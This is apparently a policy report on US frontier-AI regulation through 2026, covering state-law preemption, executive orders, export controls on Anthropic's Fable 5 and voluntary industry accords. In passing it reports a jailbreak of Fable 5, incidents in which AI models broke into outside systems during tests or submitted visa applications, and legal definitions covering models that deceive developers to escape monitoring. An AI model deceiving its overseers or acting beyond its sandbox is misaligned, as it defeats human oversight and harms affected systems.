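A senator's position on preemption doesn't reliably predict their position on safety duties. Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium and wanted compulsory federal testing of frontier models. Blackburn said that Congress shouldn't block state protections until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, so she was open to preemption on other terms. Cruz championed the moratorium but voted to remove it, and he went on promoting waivers from federal AI rules. Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, later wanted consequences for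 AI companies that broke industry safety rules.

The margin also exaggerates how one-sided opinion was. The Democratic caucus had 47 senators, so it needed only four Republicans to remove the moratorium. Once Blackburn changed sides and the sponsors expected to lose, other Republicans had nothing to gain from defending an unpopular provision. The vote does show that Republican leaders weren't willing to risk the rest of the budget bill for the moratorium.

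### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. House leaders looked for a way to include preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act, and President Trump called on Congress to set a single federal standard, either in that bill or in a separate one.

The defence bill had to pass, so its managers had a reason to drop anything that might delay it. It needed votes from both parties in the Senate, where preemption had just lost badly, and some Republicans also opposed preemption. In early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that leaders would look elsewhere to put preemption. The defence bill passed without it, and neither chamber voted on the proposal, so the episode doesn't show how many members would have supported it.

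### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, within days of the defence bill effort failing. In it, the White House gave three objections to state AI laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups; some states make companies build ideological bias into models; and some states regulate activity beyond their borders. Trump wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until it did, he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

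- The Attorney General had to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the order's policy.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider making their grants conditional on a state's AI laws. A state with an offending law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money, so a three-year grant could suspend a law for three years.
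- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal consumer law overrides a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers.

The order does not specifically address frontier safety laws. They could still have ended up on the Commerce Department's list, which had to include laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Disclosure is central to both SB 53 and RAISE. S&P Global reported that the House Republicans Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy complained in a letter that RAISE made New York a "de facto national regulator".

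The order drew criticism from the right as well as the left. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said that an executive order could not block states, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon called it "entirely unenforceable", according to Tech Policy Press. They were largely right about the law, because no federal frontier law existed for SB 53 to conflict with. The threat to withhold money was more practical, though its strength depended on how far existing statutes let agencies add conditions to grants.

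### What the Justice Department did next

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the only law that Trump's order had criticised by name. The law required companies to take steps against discrimination when they supplied or used AI for decisions such as mortgages, admissions and hiring. The Justice Department objected that it exempted algorithms designed to promote diversity or redress past discrimination.

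It's unclear how much of this was the task force's work. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force. The Commerce Department was supposed to refer laws to the task force, but its list, due on 11 March, had still not appeared.

In Colorado, federal lawyers relied on the constitutional right to equal protection. Their complaint did not mention effects on other states, although this was one of the order's three objections. A victory on equal protection grounds would do little to threaten the frontier laws SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, because they have no exemption for diversity.

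Colorado weakened its AI law before the case was decided. A court paused enforcement, and a state bill removed the law's compulsory bias audits and postponed its start to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The federal intervention probably added to the pressure, but Colorado had already delayed the law once, and Governor Polis had doubts about it when he signed it in 2024. By July the original law was gone, but a new federal proposal against state AI laws still singled it out, Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

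In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without joining the case (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had said that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. The order protected such laws only from the legislation that Trump's advisers were to propose to Congress, and did not stop the task force from challenging them.

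The Justice Department set up a separate task force in November 2026 to coordinate its own enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its purpose was not to challenge state laws.

### The March 2026 recommendations

The order also called for a proposal that Congress could turn into law. The White House published it in March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers and their control over how state agencies use AI. But they would not be allowed to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. They also would not be allowed to penalise developers when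 someone else used a model to break the law.

On a plain reading, this would have ended most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The White House offered little in return on frontier safety. It wanted national security agencies to have enough expertise to understand frontier models and to plan for their dangers, in consultation with developers. It proposed no safety duties for developers and told Congress not to create a new body to write AI rules.

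### The June 2026 draft

The Great American AI Act draft was the first of these attempts to offer substantial federal safety duties in exchange for limits on state powers. Its three-year override covered state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using them. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office said the overridden laws would include California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The document said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalization from preemption.

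Readers disagreed about what that meant. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave Illinois's SB 315 in place, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could override all three. DLA Piper's reading is more likely, because SB 315 regulates developers and Trahan's own office named Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal duties, but the federal government could have halted a state's lawsuit by filing its own.

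Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft was stricter than state law in some places and weaker in others. State laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or the required amount of damage. The draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so 60 deaths in 60 separate accidents could count. It also covered dangerous incidents that had not yet harmed anyone. But its list of reportable incidents left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which state laws include. The draft also exempted developers with less than $50 million in revenue from even the basic duties.

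Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override in their July bill, and Trahan later exempted stronger state laws from it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the other two main bills of December 2026, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would also keep stronger state laws in force.

### The case for one national rule

Complying with many state AI laws can be expensive even if each law is reasonable, because a company has to find out which ones apply to it and what each requires. States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count that S&P Global cites. If writing and following one safety framework costs $2 million a year, and adapting it for each further state costs $200,000, then three states would cost $2.4 million and fifty would cost $11.8 million. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.5% of it to comply in three states and 2.4%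 to comply in fifty.

This argument is stronger against a future with fifty frontier laws than against the present three. The three laws have similar core requirements, and companies can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when a life is at risk, meets both New York's and California's deadlines. The concern about start-ups hardly applies to these laws, because the main duties fall on companies with large revenues. It applies more to laws like Colorado's, which covered many businesses that merely used AI.

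A company trains a model once and releases it nationwide, and it can't easily train separate versions for Illinois and Texas. If Illinois requires an audit, people in Texas get any added safety and bear part of any delay, but only Illinois voters chose the policy. Evans and Langworthy had this in mind when they complained about New York.

The objection is fair, but it applies to many state laws. Large states often set rules that companies follow everywhere, and the courts usually allow it. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of those pigs live in other states. Congress can also end the problem by passing a national law. How much the objection matters depends on what that law would contain.

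**National security.** Federal agencies have classified intelligence and experts on weapons and cyberattacks, which states mostly lack. If fifty states each collected details of dangerous models, foreign governments would have fifty more places to steal them from. A state could also interfere with foreign policy, for instance by making a company reveal something American diplomats wanted to keep secret.

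The existing laws deal with part of this, since companies can redact sensitive material from what they publish, and SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. The argument also supports passing a federal safety law more than it supports removing the state laws first. If frontier models threaten national security, three imperfect state laws are better than no binding safety duties at all.

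Supporters of preemption can respond that a light federal standard improves security by helping the country stay ahead of China. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* makes a similar argument for the March recommendations. This argument works only if state laws noticeably slow development. SB 53 and RAISE probably do not, since they mostly require what leading developers had already promised to do. Illinois's audits could be more burdensome, depending on how intrusive the auditors are.

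### The case against preemption

The most common objection is that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them. This was true of the proposed 2025 moratorium. If the House version had become law, states could not have enforced SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 until 2035. In April 2026, when the moratorium would have been less than a year old, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because it was so good at finding software flaws. States would have been unable to enforce their safety laws for such models, and there would have been no binding federal law to take their place.

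The objection is weaker against the June draft, which had federal duties of its own, and critics then argued about the quality of those duties. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. A ceiling does more harm in a field that changes quickly, because Congress would have to correct its own mistakes and has been slow to pass anything on AI. A three-year limit reduces the harm, but three years covers several generations of frontier models.

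A second argument is that states can test different rules before the whole country adopts one. CSIS finds some support for this. The strictest proposals failed, milder ones became law, and the common elements of those laws have influenced federal bills. Illinois's audits could show whether enough qualified auditors exist, what they charge and whether they find anything companies missed.

States are less useful for testing whether these rules prevent disasters. The same few companies sell the same models in every state, so there is no unregulated group to compare them with. Disasters should also be very rare, so if none happened in the next five years, nobody could tell whether SB 53 had prevented one. Still, the country would learn even less under a moratorium.

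The third argument is about who should hold power, and some conservatives object to federal control on any subject. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and DeSantis insisted that Florida would go on regulating AI. People can hold this view and still want Congress to act. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

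Federalism is a weaker argument for state regulation of frontier models than of most other subjects. Local conditions matter a great deal for schools or zoning, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is about as dangerous in one state as in another. The better reason to keep state laws on frontier models is that no federal equivalent exists.

### Why preemption makes a deal so hard

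Preemption is the main thing a safety bill can offer people who don't want safety duties for their own sake. A company that faces several state laws may accept a federal law that replaces them, and some Republicans value a single light standard. Many Democrats and safety groups see preemption as a reason to oppose a bill.

A hypothetical House vote illustrates how this can defeat a popular policy. Suppose 330 of the 435 members would accept safety duties for frontier developers, but 150 of them would do so only if stronger state laws survived, 125 only if the bill overrode those laws, and 55 in either case. A bill that kept state laws would get 205 votes and a bill that overrode them would get 180. Both would fall short of the 218 needed, although about three-quarters of the House would accept the duties on some terms. A partial override could pass if 163 of the 275 members with conditions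 joined the 55 without, but it could also satisfy neither group.

The June draft disappointed Democrats and conservatives like Roy, but also the technology industry, even though much of the industry favoured preemption. The trade group NetChoice complained that the audits and data-sharing rules could expose companies' trade secrets.

Preemption has also divided Congress over child safety online. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced the Kids Online Safety Act by 13 votes to 10 and a children's privacy bill by 14 to 10, while narrower child safety bills passed without a recorded vote. Tech Policy Press reported that many Democrats opposed the two broader bills because they would override stronger state laws. Disagreement about preemption can evidently hold up a bill even when nearly everyone in Congress shares its goal, in this case protecting children.

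Both sides also have reasons to wait. Safety advocates can expect more states to pass laws, which would make companies more eager for a federal replacement and willing to accept stricter duties to get it. Companies can hope that federal lawsuits and funding threats will weaken the state laws, so that they need to concede less. Bullock saw a chance for a bargain after Mythos was announced, when Trump officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously. He wanted Congress to repair the June draft rather than abandon it.

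By December 2026, the sponsors of the three main bills had chosen to keep stronger state laws. That removed the objection that had lost the June draft so much support, but it also left the sponsors with less to offer Republicans. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

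## What the executive branch did without a new law in 2026

While members of Congress argued over state law, the Trump administration began to affect which AI models companies released and when. It did so without a new statute, using testing agreements, an executive order, an existing export-control power and many phone calls. Officials described nearly all of this as voluntary.

### Mythos and the testing agreements

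On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos but released it only as a preview to selected partners. The restricted release, named Project Glasswing, was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. The preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

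Anthropic made this decision itself, but the decision changed the discussion in the White House. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by 5 May officials were considering a formal government role in vetting models before release. Some wanted the government to have early access to each new model but no power to block its release. Axios thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to Anthropic.

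In 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By late April the White House was working on guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models.

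CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

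The testing agreements gave the government information but no power to stop a release. Companies could decline to sign, though Axios' sources said the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

### The order Trump nearly signed in May

Anonymous White House sources told Politico that the administration had split into three camps, according to IAPP's summary. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had influence with him, wanted to leave companies alone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily let the government see their models first.

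The May draft order followed the Wiles and Bessent plan. It would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, points out that the draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

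The White House invited AI executives to the signing of an AI order on 21 May, but Trump called it off hours beforehand (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). According to Semafor, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to stop, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Sacks phoned Trump that day to object.

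There are three accounts of why the objections worked, and they could all be true. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), the fullest inside account, quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" and who called the order "something doomers wanted". WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported a more practical complaint, that 90 days was too long for such a fast-moving industry.

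The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting. Executives at several of the largest companies also told officials that the White House could not put off an order forever, because the models would keep getting stronger.

Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then revived the plan. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided that the industry would accept a 30-day window and approved the order that night. WIRED's sources said little else of substance had changed.

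The episode is good evidence that a few executives with access to the president could change federal AI policy overnight. But they won only a twelve-day delay and a 60-day cut to a voluntary review. Their success also doesn't show what the industry as a whole wanted, since two of the companies with the most at stake disagreed with them. The callers may have had little persuading to do if Trump disliked regulation as much as his associates said.

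### The terms of Order 14409

Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June. The Federal Register text sets up the following procedure for frontier models:

1. Within 60 days, security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
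2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period for government access runs up to a model's release to partners, though news reports often described it as running up to public release. If the imagined company from earlier sections gave the government 30 days with its flaw-finding model and then gave partners three weeks to repair their software, the public would get the model on day 51. A company could choose shorter periods or skip the procedure.

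The tests concern only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a biological virus would not qualify. The order named no role for CAISI, which had the most experience testing companies' models. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios why, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Companies that stay out face no penalty under the order. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned that these companies might still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or in getting early access to other companies' models as trusted partners. The lawyers nevertheless considered the American approach "comparatively light-touch" beside the European Union's binding rules.

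Under section 3(c), the order's frontier-model provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But the section does not rule out all government restrictions on models. In section 5, Trump left in place agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The June export controls

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it.

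On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

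A jailbreak, or way round some of Fable's safeguards, prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had found it. The government's supporters and Anthropic disagreed about almost everything that followed.

Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials at first gave no details and only asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

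Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do so too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, taking Fable offline removed very little danger. The evidence comes from the company the letter harmed, but the government published no technical case that outsiders could compare with it.

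**How export law reached a website.** Export controls normally apply to things like weapons parts and advanced chips. The government's legal route was roughly this:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad.
2. Under the department's rules, releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
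3. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that new rules usually require.
4. Letting a foreigner use Fable or Mythos therefore counts as an export that needs a licence.

The first three steps are well established. Just Security reported that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to keep chips from China. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

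The fourth step is the doubtful one. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that access can leak the technology, because a foreign company might ask millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. But under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

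The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself covered nearly all foreigners. The Harvard essay calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein found the framework at least plausible, because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he also pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on similar grounds.

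**How the controls ended.** On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic said it would give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if the company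 didn't keep its commitments.

An outsider can't tell how much the government acted out of concern about security and how much because the company was Anthropic. The government had a report of a jailbreak in a model it already considered sensitive, and Fox's sources said officials had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the new order. But Hegseth used the occasion to celebrate throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

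### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and two days later OpenAI released it to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said that the government had requested the limited release and that it had told officials who the customers were.

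OpenAI presented this as a voluntary step, but it clearly would have preferred a normal launch. Altman began a public post about the limited launch with "Bad news". Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI opened the model to the public two days later, after a limited phase of 13 days.

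The White House objected to the words "green light". An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how to release models. But a week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Both may have been right, if the law required no approval but Lutnick's office gave it in practice.

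OpenAI also said that it was operating before the government had finished the standards promised in Order 14409. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, reports that the administration completed its voluntary framework in early August, about when the order's 60 days ran out, but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. Without the text, neither outside developers nor Congress can tell what a model has to do to avoid a delay.

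### The summer's incidents and the September accord

Until July the administration had mostly worried about people misusing models. Then several companies found that their models had broken into real computer systems without anyone intending it. OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

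These cases exposed a gap in Order 14409. Its early-access procedure takes place before a company shares a model with partners, but a model can do damage earlier, while its developer is still testing it.

The White House responded with another agreement, which Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September, about two weeks after he had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) described it as a voluntary accord. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". CAISI later became CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center's agreements with companies as voluntary.

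Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Its four commitments covered internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical safety controls and review by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no deadlines.

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a White House task force, to work out how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) says the group commissioned a report on AI risks, including the problem of keeping models under control, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

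The SI Force was stricter about incidents. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned all AI companies that late reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One of the leaders, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, was to build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted:

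| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because by February anyone can ask whether a company has an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive its first audit in 2028 and still meet the deadline. Each company also sets its own minimum standards. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would have required outside reports on the largest developers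 at least every six months.

### Legal duty, pressure and promise

Officials used the word "voluntary" for very different arrangements. A company has a legal duty if the government can punish it for refusing. A promise is voluntary if the company could decline to make it without expecting the government to retaliate. In between, a company is under pressure if it can legally refuse but officials have some other power they might use if it does.

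| Action in 2026 | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements, May | Voluntary promise | Companies could decline, and CAISI could not stop a release |
| Order 14409, June | Voluntary promise | The order invites participation and sets no penalty |
| Request to withdraw Fable, 12 June | Pressure | Officials had an export-control power and used it within hours |
| Export-control letter, 12 June | Legal duty | Companies can face penalties for breaking export law |
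| Anthropic's commitments, 30 June | Pressure | The Commerce Department could restore the controls |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June | Pressure | No order required it, but Anthropic's models were still restricted |
| Unpublished framework, August | Voluntary promise | This is how officials describe it, and the text is not public |
| Accord and its deadlines, September to December | Voluntary promise | The companies accepted no legal penalty |
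| SI Force's warning on incidents, October | Pressure | Officials threatened consequences without naming a reporting law |

Some of these cases are hard to judge. OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the action against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so fear can't be the only reason it agreed to a limited launch. The companies that signed the accord knew that the government had switched off a competitor's product in June, so they made their promises less freely than they would have a year earlier.

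A threat can work even if it is unlikely to be carried out. Suppose our imagined company would lose $60 million in sales by delaying its flaw-finding model, but $600 million if the government forced it to withdraw the model after launch. It would expect to lose less by agreeing to the delay if it thought refusing carried more than a 10% chance of a forced withdrawal. A company about to sell shares to the public would have even more to lose. Bove thought Anthropic's planned stock-market listing gave it a reason to make peace, since investors would worry about a government that could turn off its models.

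### Is it licensing by another name?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration created a licensing system without admitting it. Its case can be set out like this:

1. The government punished a company that did not do what it asked.
2. Every other developer saw this happen, so a request from the government now carries a threat.
3. The government decides what a model must achieve, who gets it early and when the public can have it.
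4. A system in which companies need the government's agreement before a release is licensing, whatever officials call it.

The administration replies that companies may refuse. Order 14409 does not authorise any licensing, companies choose when to release their models, and the tests and meetings are voluntary. In the administration's view, the Fable controls were a national security measure against one unsafe product, and OpenAI agreed to a reasonable request.

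The think tank is right that the denial in Order 14409 settles very little. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use its models. That requirement did not violate the order, because the Commerce Department was relying on a different law, but it made the order's assurance much less useful to companies.

The third premise is less secure. Officials clearly influenced two launches, but that doesn't show that every developer needed approval for every frontier model. The think tank also quoted Axios' "green light" report as if it showed formal government approval, although the White House disputed the phrase in the updated version. Unlike a licence applicant, OpenAI could have legally released GPT-5.6 on 26 June without approval and waited to see what the government did. The MONITOR Act would make it illegal to release a model without approval.

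"Informal control" describes this better than "licensing". The policy was still light-touch in terms of legal duties, because in December 2026 no general federal rule required a frontier developer to test a model, publish a safety framework or wait before a release. But a policy with few rules can leave officials with a great deal of power over a particular company.

For that company, informal control can be worse than a licence. A licence applicant normally knows the standard and the deadline, and can appeal a refusal. Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening that gave no specific reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, objected to the order's "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would extend their influence to what models are allowed to output. The Center for American Progress worried about favouritism, such as an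 administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this happened, but neither the order nor any published framework contains a safeguard against it.

Informal control also protects the public less reliably than a licence would, because it depends on officials noticing a danger and caring about it. The government acted within hours against a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, while Order 14409 provides no test for biological risks.

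### Does informal control make a statute less likely?

The administration already gets much of what a law on frontier AI models would provide. It has tested models before release, delayed two of them and obtained a promise of outside audits. A statute would add deadlines, hearings and court review, which limit officials as well as companies. If the administration values its freedom to bargain, it has a reason to prefer the current arrangement.

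Voluntary agreements also give congressional leaders a reason to hold off on legislation. Speaker Mike Johnson said on the day of the accord that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, and the White House then produced voluntary ones. The SI Force's 120-day period gives members who would rather wait another reason to do so. No frontier safety bill advanced after the accord, which is consistent with this account, but none had been advancing before it either.

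Anthropic, the company that suffered most from informal control, asked for a law, which is more direct evidence that such control increased the demand for one. On the day of the letter, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two and a half weeks later, it wanted the rules "codified in strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models before the letter arrived, so the June controls did not create this position, but they gave the company a stronger commercial reason to hold it.

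Others reached similar conclusions. Rozenshtein thought Congress would have to set standards and a process if the federal government was going to switch models on and off. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with court review and mandatory disclosure. California Insider reported that the Alliance for Secure AI asked Congress to put Order 14409 into law and make the government's review compulsory. Altman told staff he wanted "a more sustainable approach for future releases", but he did not say this required a statute.

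The safety groups and the companies want a law for reasons that partly conflict. The safety groups want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, while the companies also want protection if it tries to stop a safe one. A licensing law with clear standards and a right of appeal could satisfy both, just as some companies accept federal duties in return for relief from state law.

The pressure for a statute came mainly from companies, lawyers and advocacy groups, which don't decide which bills get a vote. The administration and Republican leaders did, and informal control suited them more than anyone else. Informal control may therefore have led to more proposals for a frontier law in 2026 while making them less eager to pass one.

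## Lobbying, campaign money and the companies' own positions

Some AI companies asked Congress for a law on frontier AI in 2026, while other parts of the industry spent money to keep regulation light. The industry's money probably strengthened the opponents of binding rules, and critics often blame it for the lack of a federal statute. But the federal government also turned down much of what the industry asked for.

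### What the filings disclose and omit

Organisations that lobby the federal government report each quarter roughly how much they spent, which lobbyists they employed, which subjects the lobbyists raised and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met, state what they asked for or break down their spending by subject. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, Anthropic lobbied on the AI provisions of the budget bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). That bill contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium, but a list of lobbying subjects would not show that.

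AI isn't one of the standard subjects on the federal lobbying disclosure form, so researchers have to search the descriptions that lobbyists write. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, found that 3,570 people had lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring.

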